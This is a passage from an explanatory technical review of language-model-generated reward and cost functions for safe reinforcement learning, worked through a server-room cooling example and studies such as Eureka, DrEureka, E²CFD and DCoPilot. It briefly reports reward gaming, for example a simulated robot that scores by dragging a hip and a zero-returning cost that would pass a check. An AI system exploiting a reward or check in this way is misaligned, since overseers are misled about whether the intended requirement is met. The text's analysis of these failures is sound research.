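Errors in recognising the facts limited the controllers more. The model that wrote the machines also labelled, from images, which facts were true at each moment. It was right about whether a drawer was open only 75 percent of the time, and about whether a window was open only 59 percent. On a task that required a robot to close and lock both, the controller trained on these labels succeeded in 53 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent when it trained on correct labels. The method keeps a probability for every state the machine might be in, instead of trusting each label. Without this safeguard, success fell to 16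 percent.

A server room avoids most of this difficulty because a fact like "inlet above 27 °C" is a comparison with a sensor reading. Its rules tend to involve quantities and deadlines instead, which plain LTL handles poorly. Signal temporal logic adds both. "Whenever the inlet exceeds 27 °C, it must return within ten minutes" becomes

$$G\big(T > 27 \Rightarrow F_{[0,10]}\; T \le 27\big)$$

This logic also comes with a *robustness* score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. For "always at or below 27 °C", the score is the smallest margin at any time in the run. Using this score directly as a reward is a problem because it depends on the past, while standard training methods assume that the current state is enough to determine the reward. For example, a room that is now at 26 °C has a score of +1 if it has never been warmer, and −4 if it reached 31 °C an hour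 ago.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build machines with clocks to restore that property. In their worked example, an object must stay within one unit of position 4 and, if it leaves, return within one unit of time. Each departure starts a timer, and a departure that lasts too long permanently loses part of the reward. The machine treats readings near the edge as uncertain. It counts an object at position 3.1, just inside the boundary, as 60 percent inside. It starts a timer for a share of the remaining 40 percent, and the reward drops from 0.10 to 0.08. The team proves that a controller with the maximum possible return satisfies the rule with probability one. In simulations, their controllers satisfied the rules more often than controllers that learned from robustness scores. The list of timers can grow without limit, so in practice the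 team caps it and counts any further timers as failures.

The paper also contains a small error that makes a formal rule impossible to satisfy. One task requires a return to the region between −2 and 2, but the printed conditions are x − 2 ≥ 0 and −(x + 2) ≥ 0, which no position can satisfy at once. This is presumably a misprint. If a language model made the same mistake, a format check would accept the formula and the controller would train on an impossible rule. To catch the mistake, an engineer can use software to check whether any state satisfies the conditions, or test the rule on a trajectory for which the correct result is known.

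Parac and colleagues note that reward machines cannot capture properties such as counting. A reward machine can count up to a small fixed number by using one state for each count, but it cannot keep a running total of squared degrees over a day, which an ordinary cost function can do in one line.

### A cost learned from text and trajectories

All the forms so far produce something an engineer can read. The last one trains a neural network to judge directly whether a trajectory breaks a written rule. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, TTCT. It trains on pairs of a trajectory and a sentence that the trajectory violates, with each trajectory ending at the step where the violation occurs. One part of the network turns the trajectory into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the sentence. Training makes the two lists similar when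 the trajectory and sentence belong together and dissimilar when they don't. The trained network then compares a new trajectory with a rule at every step and sets the cost to 1 if the similarity passes a threshold.

Another part of the TTCT network gives each step before a violation a cost between 0 and 1, according to how much the step seems to contribute to it. With a rule such as "don't touch lava after you touch grass", the cost would otherwise arrive only at the lava, although the risk began when the agent touched the grass.

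Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules for a grid world and a simulated robot. Controllers trained on the learned cost broke the rules up to four times less often than controllers trained on the true cost, and earned similar rewards. A learned cost cannot be more accurate than the true one, so the advantage probably came from assigning costs to steps before a violation. The true cost came only at the moment of violation, which also ended the run. When the team removed the part that assigns costs to earlier steps, the advantage largely disappeared. Engineers can provide such early warnings without a neural network, for example by adding a small cost for readings above 26 °C when the limit is 27 °C.

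SMALL, a more recent system for several controllers that act together, uses pre-trained language models for the same job. As Wang, Fang and colleagues describe in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, a large model first condenses the rule to one clear sentence. Hand-written code describes in words what each controller observes. A small language model then reads both texts and answers whether the controller is breaking the rule, and another network measures how similar the texts are. The cost is

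$$\hat{c} = v \cdot \max(0, s)$$

where v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and s is a score that rises with the similarity. This cost goes into the same Lagrangian objective as any other.

The team also built a benchmark, LaMaSafe, with a grid world, simulated robots and a motorway whose rules come from the UK Highway Code. In one test with two four-legged robots, SMALL reduced the violation cost from 22.4 to 5.8, while the reward fell from 12.5 to 11.6. Replacing the numerical version of the rule with random numbers raised the violation cost to 34.5, so the content of the rule mattered. Without the yes-or-no answer, the violation cost was slightly lower, at 4.8, but the reward fell to 5.1 because the robots became overcautious.

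The baseline controllers received the rule as an input, but their objective did not penalise breaking it. The comparison therefore shows that a learned cost works better than no cost, but not how it compares with a cost written as code. The system also depends on the hand-written descriptions. Without the code that picks out the relevant details, the violation cost rose to 9.6 and the reward fell to 7.9. Wang and colleagues call these descriptions brittle and say the method gives no formal guarantee.

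Numerical limits are also a problem for SMALL, because the size of its cost depends on the similarity of two texts. It would probably give similar costs to "the inlet is at 27.5 °C" and "the inlet is at 31 °C", which are nearly the same sentence, whereas squaring the excess over a 27 °C limit makes the second reading 64 times as bad. A learned cost is more useful for rules whose violations people can recognise but not easily measure, or rules whose wording changes too often for anyone to keep rewriting the code. With a learned cost, engineers have to test the network on examples, because they cannot check it by reading it.

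### Matching the form to the requirement

A separate cost function is the best starting point for most server-room safety requirements. Sensors already measure the relevant quantity, the code is short enough to check, and the operator does not have to choose a penalty weight. The other forms suit requirements that cannot be expressed as a cost on current sensor readings, or for which the penalty weight is already known. The forms also combine well. For example, a formal rule can be compiled into a cost function, and the operator can set a limit on that cost.

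| Requirement | Example for a server room | Form to ask for | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach has an agreed price | A fixed refund for each hour outside the range | Penalty in the reward | The refund and the energy term use the same currency |
| A limited allowance | At most ten minutes a day above 27 °C | Separate cost with a budget | The cost and the budget count the same thing over the same period |
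| A total that must hold every day | Squared excess of at most 4 on any day | Separate cost, with the running total among the controller's inputs | Each day separately, as well as the average |
| No exceptions | Never above 32 °C | Separate cost, plus a run-time safety layer | Violations by the trained controller, even if the budget was zero |
| An order of events | Fans speed up before a heavy job starts | LTL formula or reward machine that produces a cost | Runs with known answers, including a day with no job |
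| A deadline | Back to 27 °C within ten minutes | Signal temporal logic, or a cost function with a timer | Some state satisfies the rule, and the timer starts at the right event |
| Easy to recognise but hard to measure | Tolerable working conditions when technicians are in the aisle | Learned cost | Labelled examples that the network did not train on |

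## Generating, training and revising the reward

A language model can write a cost function for "at or below 27 °C" in seconds, but an engineer cannot tell from the code how a controller trained on it will behave. *Eureka* therefore uses a loop in which the model writes several versions, a program trains a controller on each and measures the results, and the model revises the best one. Later systems keep this loop but change some of the steps.

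The first version of a reward function usually needs revision, partly because of its weights. A language model tends to choose sensible terms, but nothing ensures that their relative sizes are appropriate, as *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

### What goes into the prompt

In *E²CFD*, Wang and colleagues give the language model a description of the task, the safety requirement and how strict it is, and the original reward and cost code. The original code shows the model which variables exist and what format the simulator requires. For a server room, the prompt would contain the completed template, the existing energy reward and a list of variables with their units.

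The variable list matters more as systems grow. *Eureka*'s examples had around ten variables. *Text2Touch* (2025), which trains a robot hand to turn objects by touch, has more than 70, and models often produced broken code until the prompt listed every variable's name and type. The type does not specify the unit, so if the inlet temperature is in Fahrenheit and the generated code uses a Celsius limit, the code runs without errors but treats almost every reading as a violation.

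Small differences in wording can also change the requirement. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) prompts a language model to write a function that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and to be "a little more conservative" by counting near-violations as unsafe. This can warn the controller early, but if the model lowers the threshold from 27 °C to 26 °C, a budget of ten minutes a day above 27 °C becomes ten minutes a day above 26 °C. An operator who wants the early warning should train on the cautious function and measure violations with one that keeps the 27 °C threshold.

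### One round of the loop

The pseudocode below follows *Eureka*, with a human review from *E²CFD* and the known answers from the template.

```
Inputs: task, written requirement, variables with units,
        original reward code, known answers,
        K (candidates per round), N (number of rounds)

best = none
feedback = empty
repeat N times:
    ask the model K times, separately, for a cost function
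    run each function on sample readings; drop any that crash
    drop any that give a wrong known answer
    a person drops any that contradict the requirement
    for each remaining function:
        train a controller for a short run
        score it with a measure fixed before the loop began
    if the top scorer beats best: best = top scorer
    feedback = code of best, its training record, its violations
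train a controller on best for the full run
test that controller under conditions it has not met
```

Requesting each candidate separately makes it unlikely that all of them are broken. If half of all replies contained an error, every candidate would fail in about 3 percent of rounds with five candidates and about 0.1 percent of rounds with ten.

The filter has to run the code as well as check its syntax. Sousa, Morte and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Reward Design for Intelligent RAN Slice Scheduling in Open RAN*, print a generated reward with two errors. One is an unclosed bracket, which a syntax check would catch. The other is a loop over `range(delta)`, which fails only when the function runs, because `delta` is a list and `range` needs a whole number. Both are presumably copying mistakes, since the team trained a controller.

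Training usually takes more resources than any other step. Su and colleagues put the price of a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 US cents, so five rounds of ten candidates would cost at most $5 in calls but would also require 50 training runs. *Text2Touch* needs 8 billion simulated steps to train a controller fully, so it ranks its five candidates per round on much shorter runs. Short runs can be misleading, especially about safety. If a server-room simulation covers only mild weather, a cost function that fails on hot afternoons would score as well as a good one. *DCoPilot* includes results from the extremes of the operating range in its feedback.

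### What the feedback can and cannot tell the model

In *DrEureka*, Ma and colleagues show a full round of feedback for a four-legged robot that balances on a yoga ball. The language model's first reward had a term for keeping the body high enough, a term for keeping the feet near the top of the ball, and a small penalty for jerky actions. The feedback gave each term's total per episode at ten points in training, along with the task score and episode length. It also included advice, such as rewriting terms that hardly change and rescaling terms that are much larger than the others. The model doubled the height term and multiplied the jerkiness penalty by five, and the mean task score rose from 116 to 408.

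Late in training, the robot's actions were about 40 percent less jerky under the second reward than under the first, measured per step and before weighting. The jerkiness penalty per episode was nonetheless larger, at −808 compared with −72, because the episodes were almost four times as long and the penalty's weight was five times as large.

The model's explanation was also partly wrong. According to the explanation, making the height term exponential would give the controller a smoother signal, but the new term still jumps from zero to nearly its full value at the same height and is almost flat above it. The improvement therefore probably came from the new weights. Feedback for a server room should include unweighted quantities, such as minutes above 27 °C and kilowatt-hours used, and engineers should check the model's explanations against its code.

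Researchers have since varied most parts of the loop. *ROOT* (2026) cites systems that search a tree of possible rewards or tune a reward's structure and parameters separately. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses a small model, gpt-4.1-nano. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) bases each revision on a diagnosis of the failure.

### E²CFD: a loop for cost functions

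Wang and colleagues define the *cost design problem* as finding the cost function whose trained controller gets the highest score F. For a requirement with budget d, the score could be

$$F(\pi) = \begin{cases} J(\pi) & J_C(\pi) \le d \\ -n & J_C(\pi) > d \end{cases}$$

where n is a very large number. A controller over budget always loses, and the others compete on reward. The J_C in this score has to use the operator's own cost function. If it used the generated one, a function that always returned zero would pass.

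*E²CFD* starts with a set of base functions. The language model writes some, and people add a few quick, imperfect ones so that the search does not depend entirely on the model. A program then checks the syntax, and a person rejects functions that clearly contradict the requirement.

Next, the framework adds each cost function to the original reward as a negative term. *E²CFD* therefore trains on a fixed penalty, and the loop has to find the right size for it by trial and error.

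The framework stops training early and scores each controller. The language model also writes the scoring function, which saves work but removes an independent check. If the model misreads "27 °C" as a limit on the room's average temperature, it may make the same mistake in both the cost function and the scoring function, in which case the score won't reveal the error.

Finally, the framework combines the K candidates into a weighted sum, using their normalised scores s_i as weights:

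$$f^w = \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i f_i$$

Suppose there are three candidate reward functions for the server room. A gives −1 for any reading above 27 °C, B gives minus the square of the excess over 27 °C, and C uses the wrong limit and gives −1 for any reading above 25 °C. Their scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Reading | A × 0.5 | B × 0.4 | C × 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
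| 28 °C | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 31 °C | −0.5 | −6.4 | −0.1 | −7.0 |

The sum still includes C's mistake, with a small weight. At 31 °C, B supplies most of the penalty even though A scored higher, because B returns larger numbers. The framework trains a controller on the sum and keeps the sum only if it beats the best earlier one. It then gives the result to the model as the starting point for the next round. Still, a weighted sum is much harder to compare with the written requirement than a single function.

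The team tested *E²CFD* on one task, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal while avoiding stationary hazards. They compared it with five established safe-learning methods and with PPO, which has no safety constraint, training each method three times for a million steps. With a cost budget of 10, every method except PPO and one of the five stayed within the limit, and *E²CFD* had the lowest cost. With a budget of zero, the cost of *E²CFD* was the closest to zero. CPO had a better spread of costs across episodes but performed the task very poorly.

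The team also varied the timing of the scoring and tried two scoring functions written by the model:

| Method | Scoring | Episodes that reached the goal | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 100% | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| *E²CFD*, first scoring function | Late | 100% | 0.000 | 1.60 |
| *E²CFD*, first scoring function | Early | 100% | 0.023 | 1.08 |
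| *E²CFD*, second scoring function | Late | 86.7% | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| *E²CFD*, second scoring function | Early | 100% | 0.039 | 1.11 |

Early scoring saved most of the extra time but allowed about one exposure in every 43 episodes, while late scoring allowed none. The second scoring function led to more exposures than the first with either timing. These results show that the loop can find a good cost function for one fixed map. Because the hazards never moved, a function could succeed by penalising particular places and then fail on a new map. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model often misses requirements when the prompt is incomplete, which is why they need the human review. They also acknowledge that handling several constraints at once would be harder.

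### When the score leaves out safety

A loop like *Eureka*'s revises the reward to improve whatever its score measures. Simulated robots can often score higher by straining their motors, so the loop steers the language model away from including safety terms in the reward.

*DrEureka* uses a safety instruction to prompt the model to include terms for stability, smoothness and other desirable properties of the task, so that the model balances them against speed while writing the reward. Engineers could add these terms by hand after the search, but they would have to define each one and guess how it interacts with the rest.

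Ma and colleagues tested the instruction on a small four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second:

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without it | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot learned to run with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

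The two reward functions help to explain the difference. Without the instruction, the model added a speed term to small penalties for jerky actions and body rotation. Nothing in that sum penalised a low body, so the robot lost little reward by dragging a hip. With the instruction, the model multiplied terms for speed, body height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, so speed could not make up for another term near zero. A body 15 centimetres too low halved the reward at any speed, and a joint outside its limits reduced the reward for that step to zero.

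The comparison covers one robot, one task and one final reward from each prompt, so it does not show how often an instruction would help. The instruction makes safety terms more likely to appear, but the selection rule did not change, so the loop can still discard them. The reward that failed on the real robot was the faster one in simulation, so a score based on speed would have ranked it higher if it had been among the candidates. Including safety in the score would be more reliable. For a server room, this means rejecting any candidate whose controller exceeds the budget. *Text2Touch* later used a similar loop for a real robot hand but did not repeat this comparison. *From Words to Safety* (2025) found that most language-based methods for robots treated safety as one objective to trade off against others, or left it out.

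### Radio slices and database settings

The requirements for mobile networks and databases, like those for server rooms, are numerical commitments. Sousa and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write rewards for a controller that divides a base station's capacity among three network slices. In their simulation, the slices served 11 users and had throughput requirements of 30, 15 and 5 megabits per second.

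The operator's first request was to meet all three requirements, with no interest in saving capacity. If e_s is a slice's throughput, ψ_s its requirement and B a scaling constant, the generated reward is

$$r = \sum_{s} \min\left(0,\ \frac{e_s - \psi_s}{B\,\psi_s}\right)$$

The reward counts only shortfalls, each measured relative to the requirement, so a surplus on one slice cannot make up for a violation on another. This avoids the problem with the S-shaped rewards described earlier.

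The second request was to hold the first two slices at their requirements and give the third as much as possible. For each slice, the code computes δ, which is throughput minus requirement, all divided by B. It adds |δ| tanh δ for the third slice and subtracts 3δ tanh δ for any other slice that falls short. If the third slice has a δ of 0.2 and the first is at its requirement, the reward is 0.039. If the controller then moves 0.1 of δ from the first slice to the third, the third slice's term rises to 0.087 and the first slice's penalty is 0.030, so the total rises to 0.057. The reward encourages small violations because the penalty, despite having three times the weight, is almost flat near zero.

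In simulation, the average throughput of every slice stayed above its requirement under both requests, and the third slice received more throughput under the second request. Momentary violations became rarer during training but did not disappear. Sousa and colleagues consider the requirements met because the averages were high enough, though the operator's request did not specify whether the requirements applied to averages. They acknowledge that they did not compare the controllers with a baseline. The model began by sorting each request into one of two predefined cases, and its code matches the paper's formula for each case, so it may have done little more than fill in a template. That could be an advantage for safety, since Su and colleagues suggest restricting generated rewards to safe templates.

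A related study, *LLM-Empowered Agentic AI for QoE-Aware Network Slicing Management in Industrial IoT* (2025), does include baselines. Its language model reads each slice's request and sets the weights in a reward function. The resulting controller earned more reward than PPO with fixed weights, and two simple placement rules scored below 50 percent on the service-quality measure. The reward comparison is hard to interpret if each controller was scored with its own weights.

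*Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (Tandon, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) presents a loop that generates and tests reward functions for computer systems whose operators have requirements but no single score. The operator lists each metric with its bounds and a priority. For Redis, an in-memory database, the only entry was a mean throughput of at least 9,500 requests per second. In each round, a language model writes ten rewards, and the loop drops those whose controllers meet the requirements less than 70 percent of the time. It compares the rest in pairs. A reward wins if it is better by a set margin on the top-priority metric. If neither is, the loop compares them on the next metric.

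In 100 evaluation runs, the resulting controllers satisfied the requirements more often than controllers trained on *Eureka*'s rewards and did about as well on an ordinary performance score. The team also compared them with controllers trained on hand-written rewards. They tested the method only on Redis and a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, and they describe the work as preliminary.

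A 70 percent threshold may be acceptable for throughput but is far too low for most safety limits. The margin can also let the score on a higher-priority goal fall over repeated comparisons. With a 5 percent margin, a candidate that scores 96 on safety can beat one that scores 100 if it saves more energy, and a candidate that scores 92 can then beat the one that scores 96 in the same way. The safety score has then dropped 8 points in two comparisons, although the candidate that scores 92 would have lost a direct comparison with the one that scores 100.

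The generated code shows why good results are not enough to validate a reward. In the pole exercise, a term meant to reward an upright pole changes by less than half a percent between vertical and the angle at which the pole counts as fallen. Another term gives a bonus while the angle is below that limit, but it checks only one direction, so a pole that has fallen the other way still earns the bonus. The controller probably learned to balance because the episode, and with it all further reward, ends when the pole falls. A server room keeps running when it overheats, so no such cutoff would compensate for a similar mistake in its reward.

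### Choosing between competing goals

A prompt with two goals leaves their relative weight up to the model. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to new and expectant mothers. Health workers can phone only some of the mothers each week, and a reward function determines who gets a call. A typical prompt is to prioritize both older mothers and mothers with little education.

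An earlier system, the Decision-Language Model (DLM), has the language model write candidate rewards and pick the best. On prompts with two goals, DLM sometimes heavily favoured one group, or picked a reward when another candidate was better for both groups. In Verma and colleagues' system, SCLM, a language model writes 20 candidates over five rounds, but a separate program scores each candidate on each goal and chooses one using a rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences.

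The operator chooses the rule. The utilitarian rule picks the highest sum of scores, the Nash rule the highest product, and the egalitarian rule the candidate whose lowest score is highest. For three imaginary server-room rewards, each rule picks a different one:

| Candidate | Safety | Energy | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
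| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

The sum and the lowest score depend on the scale of each goal. Halving the unit for energy would double the energy scores. B and C would then tie with a sum of 15, and the egalitarian rule would select B instead of C. The product is highest for B with either unit. None of the rules treats safety as a limit, so an operator should remove every candidate that breaks the safety requirement before applying any of them.

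SCLM comes with a guarantee about errors in the scores. Suppose every estimated score is at least α times the true score and at most 1/α times it, where α is between 0 and 1. The chosen candidate's true combined value V is then at least α² times the best available. Its true value can be lower than its estimate by a factor of α at most. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, which can itself be too low by a factor of α:

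$$V_{\text{chosen}} \ \ge\ \alpha\,\hat V_{\text{chosen}} \ \ge\ \alpha\,\hat V_{\text{best}} \ \ge\ \alpha^2\, V_{\text{best}}$$

If the scores are accurate to a factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 19 percent. The guarantee covers only the choice among existing candidates, so if all 20 are unsafe, SCLM picks an unsafe one.

In simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, SCLM increased the benefit to the two requested groups more than DLM did, whichever rule SCLM used. SCLM did best when it scored candidates by simulation. When a language model scored them, the results were weaker but still better than DLM's.

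In another experiment, Verma and colleagues compared two ways of preventing side effects, such as a loss for educated mothers when the request mentions only income. They either added prevention as a goal in DLM's prompt or had SCLM score it.

| Method | Change in benefit to the requested groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| DLM | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| DLM, side effects in the prompt | −0.3% | 0.276 |
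| SCLM | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| SCLM, side effects in the score | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Adding a sentence to DLM's prompt barely reduced the side effects and eliminated the benefit. Including the side effects in the score reduced them by about two-thirds without reducing the benefit. This supports the argument that *DrEureka*'s safety terms belong in the score as well as in the prompt, although DLM's task was very different and part of the data was synthetic.

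Both systems replace the reward the organisation already had. Xiong and Tambe (2026), in *VORTEX*, object that such a reward may reflect years of experience. Their system keeps it and has the model write only an addition:

$$R = R_{\text{base}} + R_h$$

Here R_h is a bonus that reflects the stated preference. In each round, existing software finds the best policy for the combined reward. The system then compares the results with those of the previous round, describes the change in words and adds that description to the prompt.

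As printed, R_h depends only on a person's characteristics, so every policy would collect the same total bonus, and adding it could not change which policy is best. The bonus presumably applies only when the programme serves that person. A language model could easily make the same mistake in a reward for a server room, for example by adding a bonus that depends only on outdoor temperature, which the controller cannot affect.

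Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The proof assumes that the software always finds the best policy, that the measure of preference has a convenient mathematical shape, and that the verbal feedback points in the right direction on average. The last assumption is the hardest to verify. Even if all three hold, the theorem guarantees no minimum performance on the original objective, because a policy that gives up most of that performance to satisfy the preference can still be Pareto-optimal.

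The simulation involved 800 mothers, half with low incomes, and up to 400 calls a round. Under the original reward, low-income mothers received 22 percent of the calls. When the planner asked for a slight preference for them, their share rose to 75 percent, which is more than a slight preference for half of the population. *VORTEX* held overall performance steadier than DLM over five rounds.

The operator of a server room could use this approach to keep a proven energy reward and have the language model add a preference for quieter fans at night. The 27 °C limit should be a separate constraint with its own allowance for violations, because a large enough bonus can outweigh any penalty included in the summed reward.

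## What trajectories from the extremes of the operating range add

Most loops described so far test each candidate reward under a single set of conditions. A data centre's conditions keep changing because operators install servers and tenants negotiate new limits. A reward that works for 100 servers at 27 °C may fail for 150 servers at 22 °C. *DCoPilot*, which Li and colleagues built at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, therefore tests every candidate at the extremes of the operating range and gives the results to the language model.

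The team wanted to produce a suitable controller sooner after a change in the room. Training a new controller takes hours, and manual adjustments can go wrong. In October 2023, for example, workers misconfigured the chilled-water system during a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore, and the overheating disrupted banking services.

### One formula for many settings

*DCoPilot* describes each specification with two parameters. The heat load, μ, depends mainly on the number of servers, and ψ stands for the SLA bounds. The language model does not write a new reward for every pair of values. It writes one *reward form*, a function that takes ψ as an argument. A simple reward form would be

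$$R(s \mid \psi) = -\,|T - \psi| - 0.1\,P$$

where T is the room temperature, ψ is the agreed temperature and P is the cooling power in kilowatts. When a tenant moves from 27 °C to 22 °C, the operator changes the argument and leaves the code alone.

The weight of 0.1 on power also stays the same, so the reward can favour a warm room when cooling takes more power, as the fixed penalty did on the hot afternoon. If cooling the room by one degree takes 8 kilowatts with 100 servers and 12 with 150, the controller gains 1 point for the cooling in both cases but loses 0.8 points for power in the first and 1.2 in the second. Only a test with the larger number of servers would reveal the mistake.

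The shared form also limits which changes *DCoPilot* can handle. In one example from the paper, increasing the servers per rack from 10 to 15 raises the heat load from 700 to 900 kilowatts, but the sensors and cooling units stay the same. A new cooling unit or a different layout would change the controller's inputs or actions, and Li and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

### What happens at the four corners

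The loop takes the minimum and maximum of each parameter and combines them:

$$e_{\text{bound}} = \{\mu_{\min}, \mu_{\max}\} \times \{\psi_{\min}, \psi_{\max}\}$$

If the room holds 100 to 150 servers and the agreed temperature ranges from 22 to 27 °C, there are four boundary specifications: 100 servers at 22 °C, 100 at 27 °C, 150 at 22 °C, and 150 at 27 °C.

In each of five rounds, the language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, writes five candidate reward forms. A program trains a separate controller for each candidate at each corner, or 20 controllers per round. It then runs the controllers and computes a violation cost and an objective score, such as energy use, from each recorded trajectory. The next prompt includes the code of the best few candidates and a summary of their results.

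"Boundary" here refers to the setting, not to how close the controller came to breaking the requirement. At the corner with 100 servers and a 27 °C target, a controller might hold the room at exactly 27 °C all day, and a near miss can just as easily happen in the middle of the range. Li and colleagues write that boundary trajectories help the language model understand safety boundaries, but they describe the feedback as metrics computed from the trajectories, not the recorded temperatures. A violation cost alone shows that a candidate did badly, but not whether the room was too hot or too cold, or at what time of day.

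The amount of detail in the summary matters too. Here are violation costs, in degrees, for two imaginary candidates:

| Boundary specification | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 servers, 22 °C | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 servers, 27 °C | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 150 servers, 22 °C | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 150 servers, 27 °C | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Candidate A probably gives too little weight to temperature when cooling is expensive. Candidate B has the same error everywhere, which would happen if the code aimed at the wrong temperature. The two need different repairs, but their averages are identical. The team says the metrics are aggregated before they go into the prompt, but doesn't say whether each corner keeps its own figure. An engineer who builds a similar loop should list each corner's metrics separately and rank candidates by their worst corner.

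### From a reward form to a controller for any setting

After the loop selects a reward form, *DCoPilot* uses it to train new controllers at settings throughout the range, not only at the corners. The experiments combined five server counts with five SLA settings, giving 25 specifications for each task. *DCoPilot* then uses the trajectories of these controllers to train a *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs the weights of another neural network.

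The hypernetwork H takes a specification e = (μ, ψ) and produces a complete controller. Training adjusts it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i,t} \log \pi_{H(e_i)}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

Here a_{i,t} is the action that the controller trained for specification i took in state s_{i,t}. The loss is small when the generated controller is likely to take the same action in that state. When the operator adds servers or agrees on a new limit, the hypernetwork produces a controller for the new values without further training.

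This works well for settings between those in the training data. The hypernetwork's average temperature error was 0.24 °C at settings it had trained on and 0.31 °C at new ones. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary network that received the specification as an extra input. Its error rose from 0.23 °C to 1.22 °C at the new settings.

The hypernetwork depends on the shared reward form. In another experiment, the language model wrote a separate reward for each specification, and the team tried to fit a hypernetwork to controllers trained on those rewards. The hypernetwork's training did not converge, and the loss stayed about 100 times higher than with a shared form. A likely reason is that separately written rewards can differ in more than their limits. If the reward for 24 °C squares the temperature error and the reward for 25 °C only counts violations, the two controllers will behave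 differently for reasons that are not in the specification.

That experiment covered one task and measured how well the hypernetwork imitated other controllers, not how often conditions in the room went outside their limits. Still, a shared form has a practical safety advantage because engineers can review one function instead of 25, but a mistake in that function affects every setting.

### Results in simulated server rooms

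Li and colleagues tested *DCoPilot* on five families of tasks in two simulated server rooms, one of them also with its outdoor cooling plant. With *DCoPilot*, the temperature's average distance outside the agreed band was between 0.01 and 0.19 °C in all five families.

Letting a language model choose the cooling actions directly gave costs of 3.13 to 5.90 °C. EvoReward, the team's name for a loop like *Eureka*'s, gave 0.99 to 8.78 °C, but its controller was trained for one specification and then tested on all of them. Its poor results mostly show that a controller trained for one room does not suit another, so they are weak evidence about the quality of its reward.

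The closest competitor used a language model to write conventional control code, the kind that adjusts cooling in proportion to the temperature error. Its costs were 0.05 to 0.36 °C, and it used at least as much energy and water as *DCoPilot*. The paper's text puts the baselines' costs at 0.77 °C and above, which does not match these figures. An operator who cares only about temperature would lose little by choosing the simpler method.

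*DCoPilot*'s advantage is clearest when the specification changes. In a 40-day simulation with changes on days 14 and 28, its violation cost stayed below 0.1 °C. EvoReward's rose to as much as 4 °C after a change, because the old controller kept running during ten days of retraining.

### Removing the corner results

The team repeated the reward search without the boundary trajectory information to measure how much it contributes. The energy score in the table is the facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, and the water score is water use relative to computing energy. Lower is better in every column.

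| Task family | Temperature cost without corner results (°C) | Temperature cost with them (°C) | Energy or water score without | Energy or water score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) First room, save energy | 1.42 | 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| (b) Second room, save energy | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| (c) Second room with a humidity limit, save energy | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| (d) First room and outdoor plant, save water | 0.07 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 3.80 |
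| (e) First room and outdoor plant, save energy and water | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.58 and 3.77 | 1.59 and 3.80 |

In family (c), the humidity cost also fell, from 0.80 percentage points to zero.

According to the text, violations rise 5 to 70 times without the corner results, but the table does not support that range. Without them, the temperature cost is about 142 times as high in (a), 41 times in (b), 44 times in (c) and 1.7 times in (e). In (d) it is less than half as high, although the table highlights *DCoPilot* as the best method there. The version for ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems, contains the same table and claim.

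Differences in degrees are easier to interpret than ratios, which exaggerate the pattern when one of the costs is almost zero. The corner results reduced the temperature cost by 1.41 °C in (a), 0.80 °C in (b), 0.43 °C in (c) and 0.13 °C in (e), but increased it by 0.11 °C in (d). The table doesn't show the spread between repeated runs, so the small differences in (d) and (e) could be due to chance.

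Chance may also have affected the larger differences. Families (a) and (d) use the same room and have the same temperature requirement, yet the search without corner results had a cost of 1.42 °C in (a) and 0.07 °C in (d). The outdoor plant and the different goal may explain part of this gap. The language model may also have happened to write a good reward for (d) and a bad one for (a).

Without corner results, the controllers in (a) to (c) broke the temperature limits more and also used more energy. If their rewards had merely undervalued safety, they should have used less. Overcooling would explain both results, because the violation cost counts temperatures below the agreed band as well as above it. If the controllers did overcool, the corner results mainly corrected waste and missed targets rather than dangerous heat.

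### What the comparison cannot separate

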